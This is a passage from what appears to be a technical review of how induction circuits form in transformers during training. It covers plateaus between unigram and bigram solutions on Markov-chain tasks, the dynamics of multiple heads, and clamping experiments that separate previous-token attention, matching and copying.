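where t runs over the positions in the context that hold i. In this report's notation, v contains p and W contains m, while copying is correct from the start. There is no softmax in either layer.

Both solutions are easy to write in this form. In the bigram solution, v is 1 at d = 1 and zero elsewhere, and W matches each state only with itself, so the score counts how often i has followed the current token. In the unigram solution, v is 1 at d = 0 and every entry of W is 1, so the score counts how often i has occurred.

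Edelman and colleagues start with all entries of v equal and all entries of W equal, and calculate two steps of gradient descent for two-state chains. In the first step, the entries of W that match a state with itself grow about four times as much as the others. This useful signal comes mainly from sequences in which one state is much more common than the other. In such a sequence, the common state is likely to be the current token, the next token and most of the history, so matching it with itself improves the prediction.

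v learns almost nothing in the first step. For a sequence of T tokens, v_d grows in proportion to (T − d)(T − d + 1)/2, which reflects only how many positions have a token d places back. With 100 tokens, this is 5,050 for the current token, 4,950 for the previous token and 1,275 for the token 50 places back. The entry for the current token grows the most, although the previous token is the useful one.

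If W has hardly changed by then, because the learning rate or the starting values of v are small, the network is close to the unigram solution, with a nearly uniform W and a v biased towards the current token. While W is uniform, every choice of v produces some kind of single-token count, because W does not distinguish between the tokens that v could pick out.

In the second step, W's bias toward matching a state with itself gives v the missing signal, and v₁ grows the most. So the model has to partly learn matching before previous-token attention can start to form. This order agrees with the three-parameter models of Reddy and of Muşat and colleagues, and with the freezing experiments of Bietti and colleagues.

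The published version of the paper uses a slightly different minimal model, with a softmax in the first layer and all parameters starting at zero. Edelman and colleagues prove that the first training step changes only W, because v has no effect on the output while W is zero. After two steps, the output is a weighted sum of the unigram and bigram solutions. The second step has to be much larger than the first, which is consistent with the loss dropping quickly at first and then taking much longer to drop again.

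The calculation explains the order of learning better than it explains the plateau. It covers two large steps, so it can't show how long a network will stay at any stage. In simulations of the original minimal model, training also spent little or no time at the unigram solution, even though the model can represent it. Edelman and colleagues suspect that the unigram solution itself delays the circuit's formation, since transformers learned faster on chains in which single-token frequencies carry no information.

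### Why odd distances grow together

The calculation predicts that v₁ grows the most in the second step. Unexpectedly, it also predicts that v₃, v₅ and the other v_d with odd d grow, while those with even d fall behind, even though only d = 1 is part of the correct solution.

Looking back an odd number of places helps both in chains that nearly always alternate and in chains that nearly always repeat their last token. Looking back an even number of places helps in the repeating chains but hurts in the alternating ones, so the gradients for even distances largely cancel over many random chains. In an alternating chain such as 0 1 0 1 0 1, the token three places after a 0 is usually 1, just like the token one place after it. Looking back three places therefore gives the right prediction, and looking back two places gives the wrong one. In a repeating chain such as 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1, both distances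 usually give the right prediction.

The cancellation is exact in a simple case. Suppose both states have the same probability of repeating, and let λ be that probability minus the probability of switching. Tokens d places apart then have a correlation of λ^d. The useful signal for looking back d places is proportional to the average of λ^(d+1) over the training chains. If λ is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, this average is zero for every even d, while it is 1/3 for d = 1, 1/5 for d = 3 and 1/7 for d = 5.

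Edelman and colleagues then looked for the pattern in full transformers. It appeared in the first layer's position weights at short distances, just before the second drop. This is better evidence for the minimal model than the shape of the loss curve, because a generic account of plateaus would not predict it. One weakness is that the published version reports the pattern only as an observation that a more careful analysis should recover, whereas the original paper derives it for the model without a softmax.

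### Why shorter histories are near-stationary points

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, study the plateaus. They consider sequences in which each token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens, so the best strategy is an n-gram solution. They prove that the solutions using shorter histories are near-stationary points.

Varre and colleagues use a two-layer transformer. Each first-layer head copies the token from a fixed number of places back, and the second layer compares the resulting histories with the current one. It attends equally to all the places where they match and averages the tokens there. To make the network use only the last k − 1 tokens, they switch off the heads that copy from further back and zero the second-layer weights that would read their output.

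The proof starts from a formula for the gradient. If q_i is the predicted probability of token i and p_i is the true one, the slope of the loss with respect to any weight θ is the average over all sequences of

Σ_i (q_i − p_i) × ∂ log q_i/∂θ

The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is how sensitive the prediction is to the weight. The average can be zero even when the individual errors are large.

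Suppose the next token depends on the previous two, and the current token is 0. The true probability that the next token is 1 is 0.9 if the token before the current one was also 0, and 0.3 if it was 1. When the two cases are equally common, the bigram solution predicts 0.6 in both, so its errors are −0.3 and +0.3. A weight that changes both predictions by the same amount makes one error smaller and the other larger, so its gradient is zero.

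To improve, the network has to treat the two cases differently, which requires a first-layer head that copies the older token and a second-layer weight that reads the copy. Both are zero at the bigram solution, so changing one without the other has no effect. Near this solution, the network is in the same situation as the product model with two factors that start at zero.

The rest of the proof shows that no other weight can distinguish the cases either. When the attention weights are very large, the softmax gives almost no attention to positions where the recent history doesn't match. These positions also contribute almost nothing to the gradient, because the slope of a softmax is proportional to the attention it gives. The remaining positions all have the same recent history, and the network's sensitivity depends only on that history.

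The result is exact only as the attention weights and the sequence length go to infinity. For weights of size c and sequences of length T, Varre and colleagues bound the gradient, up to constant factors, by two terms: √c times the mean squared error of the counts, and T√c e^(−c). The second term is easy to make small. With T = 100 and c = 20, it is below one millionth.

The first term is the greater limitation. They say that it falls exponentially with T, but the mean squared error of an estimated frequency normally falls only as 1/T. With five states and 100 tokens, the current token has occurred about 20 times, so the squared error of the estimated row is typically about 0.03. The gradient still vanishes for very long sequences, but the bound doesn't guarantee a tiny gradient at the lengths used in these experiments.

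In the model of Muşat and colleagues, matching still gets a weak gradient when the first layer is untrained. Varre and colleagues switch the unused heads off completely, which removes this gradient. A real network that starts with roughly even attention probably has some of this gradient.

The theorem doesn't describe the path between these points, prove that training reaches them, or show how long training stays near one. Varre and colleagues suggest that curvature or the noise from random batches eventually moves the network away, but they leave the details to future work.

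The theorem also does not determine the order of the stages, so it does not explain why networks usually start with the previous token. A solution that matches only the token two places back can be near-stationary too, and with random transition tables that token is on average as informative as the previous one.

### How several heads divide the work

Varre and colleagues also followed a network with two first-layer heads as it learned a trigram task with five states and sequences of 32 tokens. At first, both heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, so they supplied the same information. The last drop in loss came when one head switched to attending to the token two places back.

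Varre and colleagues point out that the proof by Chen and colleagues has no such plateaus, because it assumes that training happens in stages and that the heads start out biased.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied how attention heads come to divide the work. In their main experiment, the next token depends on the previous twelve, which form three groups of four that influence it to different degrees. The rule stays the same throughout training, so the network can learn it in its weights and doesn't need an induction circuit. One attention layer with three heads is enough for this task.

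All three heads first learned to attend to the most influential group. One then switched to the second group, and later another switched to the third. Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive and the second cooperative. As the heads' attention shifted, the network's predictions first resembled those of a network with only four tokens of context, then eight, and finally all twelve.

The stages depended on differences between the groups and between the heads. When all the groups had equal influence, the network learned one of them first and then the other two together, in two stages instead of three. Smaller random starting weights made learning slower. When the heads started identical, their gradients stayed identical, and the network learned only the first group.

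To analyze this, Yüksel and colleagues use gradient flow on a simpler regression task, in which each head has one attention score per position and a matrix that transforms the input it attends to. They prove that h identical heads all converge to the most influential position, where each supplies 1/h of the required output. Each head's attention is then entirely on that position, where the softmax has zero slope, so it stops changing. If the heads start with differences of size ε, they stay close to this shared path for a time of at least order log(1/ε). These differences eventually separate the heads, but their size affects the timing only logarithmically, as at an ordinary saddle point.

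When a head moves to a new position, its output matrix changes before its attention does, so it temporarily applies the new transformation to the old position. This adds an error to the prediction. The other heads cancel the error by learning the opposite transformation, then undo this once the head has moved. Yüksel and colleagues saw the same compensation in a small transformer on the original task. Their proof that the head reaches the second position assumes that the other heads adjust immediately and that the moving head already has a slight bias towards that position.

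The network also completed fewer stages before it began to overfit when it had less training data. With 600 training sequences, for example, it gave little attention to the third group even after it had started fitting noise. This agrees with Lavie and colleagues' result that too little data can keep an attention pattern from forming, though here the missing pattern was the last in a series.

These results suggest a second source of delay in networks with several heads. After the first pattern forms, another cannot form until one head diverges from the others. The three-parameter models have only one head per layer, so they don't include this delay. However, the evidence comes from a one-layer task and may not apply to induction circuits, where the previous-token head gets its gradient only through the second layer.

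### Between counting tokens and counting pairs

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) show in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-grams* that an induction head can compute everything between the unigram and bigram solutions, even though the definitions of the two make them look like separate programs with a jump from one to the other. They assume that the first-layer heads already copy the right tokens and examine what the second layer does when its matching weights are finite.

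For an ordinary Markov chain, each place where the previous token matches the current one gets e^β times as much attention as each place where it doesn't. The number β measures the strength of matching, like m. In the context 0 1 0 1 1 0, five tokens have a predecessor. Two of these predecessors are 0, and both lead to a 1. The other three are 1, and they lead to 0, 1 and 0. The head therefore gives 1 a probability of

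(2e^β + 1)/(2e^β + 3)

With β = 0, this is 3/5, the frequency of 1 among those five tokens. As β grows, it approaches 1, the raw bigram frequency. At β of about 0.92, it equals 3/4, the best estimate. Weak matching therefore smooths the head's estimate, so that a few observations don't influence it too much. The ideal β depends on the context length and the number of states.

A special token at the start of the sequence can also smooth the estimate. If the head always gives this token some attention, and the token's content is an equal mix of all the states, this adds a constant to every count. With very strong matching and the right amount of attention on the special token, the head computes the add-one estimate exactly, which is again 3/4 here.

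D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on five-state sequences in which each token depends on the previous two. Transformers trained without the special token spread their attention over places where only one of the two tokens matched, while those trained with it gave it a fixed share of their attention. Both made nearly the best possible predictions.

They then drew the transition tables so that contexts ending in the same token had similar successors, which made partial matches informative. The networks used partial matches even when they had the special token, and they gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to a match on the older one. A hand-built circuit with only two trainable numbers, one for each position, did about as well as the fully trained transformers.

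Varre and colleagues' near-stationary points require infinitely strong matching. Varre and colleagues say it is unclear which estimate a transformer learns from finite sequences, but D'Angelo and colleagues' results suggest that it is often a smoothed one, so a network on a plateau may be near one of these points but not exactly at it. The change from the unigram to the bigram solution can also be continuous in the weights. In the example, the probability of 1 rises smoothly from 0.60 to 0.95 as β rises from 0 to 3.

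## Whether the simpler solution helps or delays the induction head

Explanations based on toy models differ on whether the simpler solution helps or delays the induction circuit. In Reddy's formula, guessing among the context's labels makes copying (c) positive, which starts the formation of the rest of the circuit. In the Markov chain task, Edelman and colleagues suspect that the unigram solution delays the circuit. The difference is odd because both early solutions amount to averaging over the context and copying the average to the output.

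### Chains with and without a unigram signal

To test their suspicion, Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains but kept the original test. A chain with states 0 and 1 is defined by the probability that 0 follows a 0 and the probability that 0 follows a 1. They drew one of these, x, at random between 0 and 1, and drew the other within 0.2 of x + s(1 − 2x), where the setting s runs from 0 to 1. They then assigned the two probabilities to the states at random.

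At s = 0, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the next token hardly depends on the current one and the unigram solution is close to the best possible. At s = 1, they add up to about 1. If 0 follows 0 with probability 0.8, it follows 1 with probability about 0.2, so both states are about equally common and counting them helps little.

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on chains with varying amounts of unigram signal and tested them all on the original, uniformly random chains. The networks trained with little unigram signal learned much faster and had no long plateau, even though the test chains did have that signal.

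This is the most direct evidence that the unigram solution causes delay, but the new data also changed how much matching lowers the loss. In long contexts, the bigram solution's loss is lower than the unigram solution's by about 0.08 nats on the original chains and by 0.19 nats on chains that are exactly symmetric between the two states. This larger improvement could shorten the plateau even if the unigram solution caused no delay. At the other end of the range, matching lowers the loss by almost nothing, so slow learning is expected there.

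The unigram signal also never fully disappears. In the example with 0.8, the other probability can be from 0 to 0.4, so the long-run share of 0s ranges from zero to two thirds. Edelman and colleagues conclude only that the unigram solution "may delay" the final one.

Their minimal model suggests how the delay could arise. On exactly symmetric chains, the first gradient step loses its strong push towards the current token, which is the wrong one. The remaining push is smaller by a factor of about the sequence length T and points slightly away from that token.

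However, the early signal for matching also gets weaker on symmetric chains, falling from order T² to roughly order T, because most of it came from chains with one common state. Edelman and colleagues use both kinds of chain in a proof that two gradient steps can produce the bigram solution. The first step, on the original chains, biases matching towards identical states. The second, on symmetric chains, uses that bias to train attention to the previous token. In this model, then, chains with a unigram signal help train matching but hinder the training of attention to the previous token. The model can't show whether the unigram solution helps with copying, because copying is correct from the start.

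### A fixed pattern alongside the induction head

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, analyze a network that has to learn a fixed pattern and an induction head together. Each input is a sequence of L random numbers, and the network has two outputs:

- The first must reproduce the number two places before the last one. Wang and colleagues call this a 4-gram, since the prediction depends on at most the last three tokens.
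- The second must reproduce the output of an ideal induction head, which averages the earlier numbers and gives more weight to those whose predecessor matches the last number.

The targets carry weights of α/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + α), so a larger α puts more emphasis on the 4-gram.

Wang and colleagues train the first layer alone, and it learns to attend to the previous token. They then freeze it and train the second layer, which has a separate head for each output. As in other staged proofs, p is therefore complete before m and c start to change.

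They prove that the 4-gram output loses at least 99% of its error in a time that doesn't grow with L, while the induction output has hardly improved. The induction output then stays on a plateau for a gradient-flow time proportional to

(1 + α)² L log(1/σ)/w²

Here σ is the starting size of the weights, and w² is the strength of matching in the target.

The 4-gram comes first partly because it only requires attending to a position, which a single number controls and which changes quickly from the start. Matching strength is the product of a query weight and a key weight that both start at size σ, so it grows exponentially from almost nothing. Another reason is that the induction output contributes little to the loss in long sequences. As in the two-factor product model, the transition is sharp because exponential growth makes the drop shorter than the plateau by a factor of about log(1/σ).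 This factor is only 4.6 for the σ of 0.01 used in the simulation.

The 4-gram neither helps nor delays the induction head, because the two heads train independently once the first layer stops changing. Raising α from 1 to 3 does make the plateau about four times as long, but only because the induction output then counts for less in the loss. On a loss curve, this longer plateau would look just like interference from the 4-gram. Conversely, a larger reduction in loss from matching may explain some of the faster learning on Edelman and colleagues' symmetric chains.

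A simpler solution does help within the induction head itself. As in the three-parameter models, learning to average the context trains c first, which here takes time of order L. The plateau would last longer if c stayed near its tiny starting value.

Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, training both layers together. The position weights grew first, and the loss left its plateau as the query and key weights grew. These measurements add up the weights of all the heads, so they don't show whether an induction head formed or whether the earlier learning helped it form.

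### Two strategies that share a layer

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the simpler solution both helped and hindered the induction circuit in the same network. They used the item-label task with handwritten characters as the items, but each of the 12,800 classes of character kept the same label throughout training. Each context contained two item-label pairs, one of which always came from the query's class. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each, and could solve the task with an induction circuit or by remembering labels.

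The network eventually combined memorization with copying from the context. It stores in its weights which label belongs to the query's class, but it has to find that label in the context and copy it. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, or recall for short. To distinguish it from induction, they swapped the two labels in test sequences, so that an induction circuit gives the new label and recall gives the old one. Induction dominated first, the two coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and recall then took over.

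The takeover happened almost entirely in the first layer. During the induction phase, its heads attended from each label to the previous token, and later they attended from each label to itself. The second-layer heads kept attending to a label and copying it. When Singh and colleagues combined the final second layer with the first layer from earlier snapshots, the network behaved as it originally had at every point after the initial plateau. In the toy models' notation, p changed while m and c stayed nearly the same.

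Singh and colleagues then tested whether learning recall helps induction. When every sequence had new random labels, only induction could work, and the network got stuck on a plateau. It learned quickly when they inserted the second layer and output weights from the end of the ordinary run and held them fixed. The earlier induction phase might have shaped these weights, so they repeated the test with weights from a run in which only recall could succeed. An induction circuit formed only with weights taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run.

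Recall can also block induction. Singh and colleagues took snapshots from the recall-only run and continued training on data that allowed both strategies. Induction appeared briefly when they started from early snapshots, but never when they started from later ones.

The researchers extended their three-vector product model to reproduce the rise and fall of induction. Both strategies use the vectors **b** and **c**, but induction also needs **a**, while recall needs **d**. The loss penalizes having both **a** and **d**. Recall develops more slowly because **d** has 160 entries and **a** has only 20, but a small constant makes recall better in the end. Without that constant, induction persists in the simulation. This suggested that induction would also persist in transformers if recall lost its advantage, which can be done by using the same image for the query and its match in the context,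 making induction easier. Induction then persisted in both the small transformer and a 12-layer one. The successful prediction supports the model's account of why induction fades, but is weaker evidence about why it forms.

Recall is simpler than induction in that a one-layer transformer can learn it, but it develops more slowly, and induction dominates first. The experiments therefore show that partly learning one strategy can build parts for another, not that a network benefits from completing the simpler strategy first. Induction doesn't seem to help recall in turn, since recall developed much as before when Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token.

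### Reused parts and lost gradients

One rule could reconcile these results. A simpler solution helps when it trains a part that the induction circuit reuses. It delays the circuit when it removes the gradient that would train the other parts, or pushes one of them the wrong way. The rule is inferred from separate studies, none of which tested it as a whole.

Singh and colleagues' experiments fit the reuse explanation best, because they moved the shared parts from one network to another. They also show that reuse has limits, since the late recall weights failed even on random labels. Recall couldn't lower the loss on those labels, so a lost gradient doesn't explain the failure. The second layer had probably become too specialized.

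Wang and colleagues' 4-gram fits too, but only because they gave it a separate head. Gibson and colleagues describe a less artificial case, in which a transformer can memorize a fixed set of Markov chains or learn to estimate new ones. With enough chains, the number of updates before the induction circuit forms no longer depends on the number of chains. Slow memorization apparently neither helps nor delays the circuit in this case, although it can replace the circuit later.

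The results on the Markov chain task are the hardest to explain. The unigram solution should train c just as guessing among labels does. Symmetric chains remove most of the reason to learn the unigram solution, yet Edelman and colleagues' networks learned faster on them. Reddy's L = N test also removed the early solution, but most of its runs failed.

Symmetric chains probably differ from the L = N test because they still give c a weak slope. In a chain that tends to repeat its last token, the average of the context leans towards the next state. In an alternating chain, the average is close to even and does little harm. If the states are +1 and −1, the next token's average correlation with the previous 100 tokens is about 0.02 over exactly symmetric chains. On the original chains, unequal frequencies alone give about 0.23. In the L = N test, the corresponding signal is exactly zero. Copying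 can therefore still begin on symmetric chains, without a long stay at the unigram solution.

There is some evidence for both kinds of harm. The near-stationary points that Varre and colleagues identified are examples of a lost gradient. Whether the unigram solution pushes the network in the wrong direction depends partly on where the network computes it. Gibson and colleagues traced this by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average value. In their transformer, the first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the feed-forward layer after it turns the result directly into a prediction, so the unigram solution trains little of the second layer. It also uses the first attention layer, which the induction circuit needs for picking out the previous token.

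Yüksel and colleagues observed heads crowding onto one pattern, which is a similar obstacle. This happened with different optimizers, starting scales and dataset sizes.

Changing the training chains can't separate these effects, because it also changes the reward for matching. A better experiment would keep the original chains and add the unigram prediction to the network's logits from the start. The network would then begin with the unigram solution's loss, but without the weights that normally produce it. If the circuit formed sooner, those weights must have been an obstacle. If it formed later, learning them must have helped, most likely by training c. If the time stayed the same, the lost gradient would be the best explanation, although the weights' helpful and harmful effects could also cancel out.

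Researchers could settle that last case by copying weights from a network on the unigram plateau into two new networks, with only the value and output weights going into the first and only the first-layer attention weights into the second. If the rule holds, the circuit will form after fewer updates than usual in the first network and after more in the second.

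## Experiments that fix part of the circuit during training

Copying trained weights into a new network can give misleading results, because networks differ in where they store the same information. In 2024, Singh and colleagues fixed a new network's first layer at the weights of a fully trained one. The second layer learned quickly if both networks had started from the same random weights, but much more slowly otherwise. The second layer has to read from the directions of the residual stream that a previous-token head writes into, and the random starting weights seem to determine those directions.

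Singh and colleagues therefore clamped activations instead of weights, holding them at their correct values throughout training. The idea comes from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to switch chosen nerve cells on or off.

### Progress measures and clamps

Most studies of the phase change rely on progress measures, which are quantities tracked during ordinary training, such as the attention each token gives to the token before it. If a progress measure jumps when the loss drops, the part of the circuit it describes may have caused the drop. But the measure may also have jumped because another part improved, as happened in the three-vector model.

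Singh and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a transformer. They took snapshots from an ordinary training run, gave one second-layer head in each snapshot perfect attention to the correct label, and measured the remaining loss, which should come only from poor copying. This loss also plateaued and then dropped suddenly, as if copying were abrupt. But when they supplied the same perfect attention from the start of a new run, the network learned copying smoothly. Copying therefore improved suddenly in the ordinary run because it depended on the other parts of the circuit.

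Progress measures are still useful. In this comparison, they correctly showed that copying is easier to learn than the rest of the circuit, and they can be computed from saved snapshots, while every clamp requires a new training run. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clamped run takes about three times as much compute per step as a progress measure does, although clamped networks usually need fewer steps.

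### The network and its task

The transformer has two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. It learns the item-label task with two pairs per sequence and five possible labels. The items are handwritten characters from 50 classes, with one image per class.

This gives 78,400 possible training sequences. To check that the network wasn't memorizing them, Singh and colleagues tested it on characters from 100 new classes and on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training, and it succeeded on both.

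Before accuracy rose from its 50% plateau, the first-layer heads contributed directly to the output. By the end of training, cutting that direct connection lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

In the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head active. They chose the head that learned the task soonest when it was the only one active.

### Supplying one part after another

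The table shows how the loss changed. Singh and colleagues give the lengths of the drops in "iterations", but other details of their runs suggest that an iteration is one training sequence. With 32 sequences per batch, 200,000 sequences would be about 6,300 updates.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 sequences |
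| Previous-token attention | Everything else | Much the same |
| First-layer output | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 sequences |
| Attention to the correct label | Copying | Smooth, exponential fall |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 sequences |
| First-layer output and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |

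Singh and colleagues supplied previous-token attention by clamping one first-layer head to attend entirely to the token before the current one. The network still had to learn to write that token's content into the residual stream and to read it in the second layer. Clamping several heads made little difference, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely. Some first-layer heads probably help with copying, which they can't do if they have to attend to the previous token.

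The next clamp supplied everything the first layer contributes to matching. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the second layer computed its attention from the tokens A A 0 B A, where each label's position holds its item. It then used this attention to average the original tokens. This makes the task somewhat easier, because the matching information and the original tokens never share a vector. The phase change still occurred, so the second layer must contain interacting parts of its own.

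Singh and colleagues isolated copying by making the second-layer head attend only to the correct label. They isolated everything except copying by using that head's attention scores for the two labels in the context as the network's output logits, and setting the logits of the other three labels to −1 billion. The second clamp rules out the absent labels from the start, so the network begins by performing about as well as a guess between two labels. The short plateau that remains must come from the first layer and matching.

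### Three interacting parts

The loss fell smoothly, or nearly so, when the network had one part left to learn, and abruptly when it had two or more. Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact to produce the phase change:

- the first layer, which attends to the previous token and writes its content into the current token's vector
- matching in the second layer
- copying the label to the output

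When the first layer was supplied, the network learned matching smoothly only if copying was supplied too, so copying must contribute to the phase change. This agrees with the three-parameter models, in which matching gets no gradient until copying has begun. Earlier accounts concentrated on the first layer and matching, and often assumed that copying was easy.

The first part of the circuit includes more than p does in the toy models. Reddy's formula and Muşat and colleagues' network both provide a clean buffer for the previous token, so only the attention has to be learned. The clamping experiments suggest that writing to the buffer and reading from it can matter more than the attention. Olsson and colleagues' smeared key puts the previous token's information directly into the key, so it is closer to supplying the first layer's output than to supplying only its attention.

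Previous-token attention may also have mattered little because the context was short. In Muşat and colleagues' formula, with two pairs, the last label already places a third of its attention on its item when the first layer is untrained. Perfect attention can therefore strengthen the initial matching signal only threefold. With 16 pairs, it would strengthen the signal 31-fold.

Singh and colleagues never tested the first layer alone, with both matching and copying supplied. In the closest experiment, from their 2025 paper, the network learned random labels quickly when given a trained second layer and output weights. This shows that the first layer isn't slow once the other parts are in place, but not that it learns smoothly.

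A single part of the circuit can have its own plateau when the context is long. Suppose we supply the output weight in Zucchet and colleagues' model of a single search, leaving only attention to learn. The relevant token's share of the attention, α, grows at a rate of about α²(1 − α)³. With 512 tokens, α takes about 513 units of gradient-flow time to reach 10%, then only 18 more to reach 50%. With five tokens, α starts at 20%, and the loss initially falls at three quarters of its maximum speed.

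Singh and colleagues used sequences of five tokens, so their smooth curves may depend partly on the short context. Lavie and colleagues trained a previous-token head by itself on longer sequences and found an abrupt change, although it came with more training data, not more training time.

### Attention to the wrong label

Singh and colleagues also fixed how one second-layer head divided its attention between the correct label and the wrong one, leaving the other heads free to learn. As they moved from attention only on the correct label towards an even split, the loss still fell smoothly, but more slowly. With an even split, the usual plateau and drop returned, because the fixed head no longer helped and the network had to use the others.

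When the clamped head attended only to the wrong label, the loss again fell smoothly. The network copied both labels from the context and then subtracted the wrong one. Singh and colleagues sometimes saw this solution arise without clamping when there were only two possible labels.

With two pairs and two possible labels, L = N in Reddy's formula, so the network can start learning either the induction circuit or a process of elimination. Elimination works well with two labels, since ruling out one leaves the answer. Singh and colleagues suggest that elimination doesn't arise on its own with more labels because slightly imperfect versions of it work less reliably across different pairs of labels.

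### More classes and more labels

If the three parts are real, different changes to the data should slow different parts. Singh and colleagues increased the number of character classes in one set of runs and the number of labels in another. Both changes delayed the phase change in the full network, so the ordinary loss curve couldn't show which part each change had slowed.

With clamps, adding classes slowed only matching, which has to tell the characters apart, and adding labels slowed only copying, which has to send each label to its own output. When Singh and colleagues supplied only the first layer, so that the network learned matching and copying together, both changes had an effect.

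Bietti and colleagues had reported a similar division on their task with trigger letters. The network learned to use the context more slowly when triggers were few or rare. They attributed this to slow learning of the output matrix, which had fewer examples of the letters it had to copy. Choosing new triggers for each sequence also slowed learning. They attributed that to the attention matrices, which then had to match more letters. This evidence comes from progress measures, so it is weaker than the clamping results.

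The effect of the number of labels contradicts a simple reading of Reddy's formula. With two pairs, the initial slope in c is 0.12 for 5 labels and about 0.17 for 15, so copying should start slightly faster with more labels. The formula uses one number for copying, so an improvement on one label improves all of them. A transformer may instead have to learn each label more or less separately, and each label appears in 40% of contexts when there are 5 labels but only 13% when there are 15.

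The network took longer to learn more labels with most of the random starting weights that Singh and colleagues tried, but in some runs it learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

### Several heads doing the same job

When all eight second-layer heads trained together, several became induction heads, one much stronger than the others. The finished network reached 98% accuracy with only that head active, and about 98% with only the other seven. The heads' contributions add up, so the weaker ones together can replace the strongest.

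Removing any one of the other seven heads had almost no effect, although one of them reached 75% accuracy alone. Researchers often remove one head at a time to see which are important, and this result shows that the method can miss a head that is able to do much of the task. The first layer was redundant too. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, and an induction head could use more than one of them.

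Singh and colleagues trained the network eight times from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active, a different one each time. Every version reached near-perfect accuracy, so one induction head is enough to solve the task, but the phase change came later than with all eight heads active. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to form in the full network, where it became the strongest.

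The product model offers one reason why extra heads help. With three factors, a head whose factors start twice as large spends half as long on the plateau, and a network with more heads is more likely to have one with large starting factors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Singh and colleagues trained the fastest head with just one of the slower ones, the loss curve came close to that of the full network. If only the fastest head mattered, adding a slower one would have made no difference. The heads probably speed up each other's learning, perhaps because any head that begins to find the right label improves the gradient for the shared parts of the network.

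The order in which the remaining heads formed is harder to explain. The second head to form in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues tested whether later heads specialize in correcting the errors of earlier ones and got mixed results.

### Supplying attention in other tasks

Researchers have also shortened plateaus by supplying the attention pattern in tasks that don't need an induction circuit. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each adjacent pair modulo 17. Each output always depends on the same positions, so the network doesn't need to match tokens by content.

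During the plateau, the network got the first output right, since it was a copy of the first number, and tended to repeat one token for the rest. Attention to the relevant positions was already rising, though the loss barely moved. To test whether attention was delaying learning, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention values at those positions by a constant. Multiplying by 10 made the network learn sooner, while multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau longer.

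They then took trained parts from a finished run, froze them, and trained the remaining parts from scratch. When they froze the trained embeddings and attention weights, the network learned much faster and had no significant plateau. Freezing the trained feed-forward layer, or the trained embeddings and output layer, did not remove the plateau. Their main experiments used linear attention, so the softmax can't have caused the plateau.

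This is compatible with Singh and colleagues' finding that previous-token attention hardly helped, since that attention is useful only after the second layer has learned to use it. The attention that Gopalani and Hu supplied carries information straight to the layers that produce the answer. In the induction circuit, the second layer's attention to the correct label plays that role, and supplying it did remove the plateau.

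Baherwani and colleagues biased attention towards the correct inputs in their parity task, as they had with cellular automata. When each output depended on eight of the 16 input bits, the network learned in under 1,000 steps with the bias and made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it.

The MLP-Mixer combines positions using learned weights that stay the same for every input, whereas a transformer computes attention from the tokens. It learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer when each output depended on three inputs, which suggests that the transformer's difficulty lay in finding the right positions rather than calculating parity. But the MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer on cellular automata, probably because it had to learn the same local pattern separately at each position.

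These tasks show that learning where to attend can cause a plateau, but they reveal little about how the parts of an induction circuit interact. Baherwani and colleagues note that content-dependent attention patterns, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently from the positional patterns they studied.

Minegishi and colleagues did the opposite and held a network at a partial solution. For this test, they used two possible assignments of labels to items and four example pairs, none of which included the query item. They masked the attention so that the network could use the query and the labels in the context, but not which label went with which item.

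The query then has two candidate labels, and the network can rule one out if it appears in the context. With K classes and K labels, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1). Otherwise the network has to guess between the two. The predicted accuracy is 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32, and the masked networks' accuracy was very close to these predictions.

The calculation also explains why one plateau disappears in some versions of the task. With many classes, the partial solution, which uses only the labels, is hardly better than ignoring the context. In runs with three assignments and 128 or 256 classes, the ordinary network skipped that plateau.

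### How much depends on the random seed

In Baherwani and colleagues' parity task with three inputs per output, the total loss falls in abrupt steps, one for each output bit the network learns. In one case they examined closely, two heads with nearly even attention shifted together to attend to the inputs needed for that bit. The network learned the output bits in different orders and at different times depending on the random seed.

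The order in which the parts form should be more predictable for the induction circuit than for the parity task. The output bits in the parity task all pose the same kind of problem, like the interchangeable factors of the product model, so the starting weights and the random batches can easily decide which comes first. Copying, matching and previous-token attention aren't interchangeable, so the models with nested softmaxes predict that the seed should affect the timing much more than the order in which the parts begin to grow.

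The evidence on induction tasks is consistent with this, though no experiment has tested it directly. Singh and colleagues repeated their work with five sets of starting weights and used the clamps to find the same three parts each time. Heads that learned faster alone generally became stronger in the full network, but the relationship was loose. Changing the order of the training data made little or no difference. In Edelman and colleagues' ten runs on Markov chains, the stages stayed the same while the length of the plateau varied.

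### Smooth accuracy and abrupt circuits

The accuracy of Minegishi and colleagues' network rose in clear jumps when each layer had one head, but much more smoothly when each had two. With two heads, one learned a solution that ignored the context while the other went on to link each item with its label, so the network could keep one solution while it developed another.

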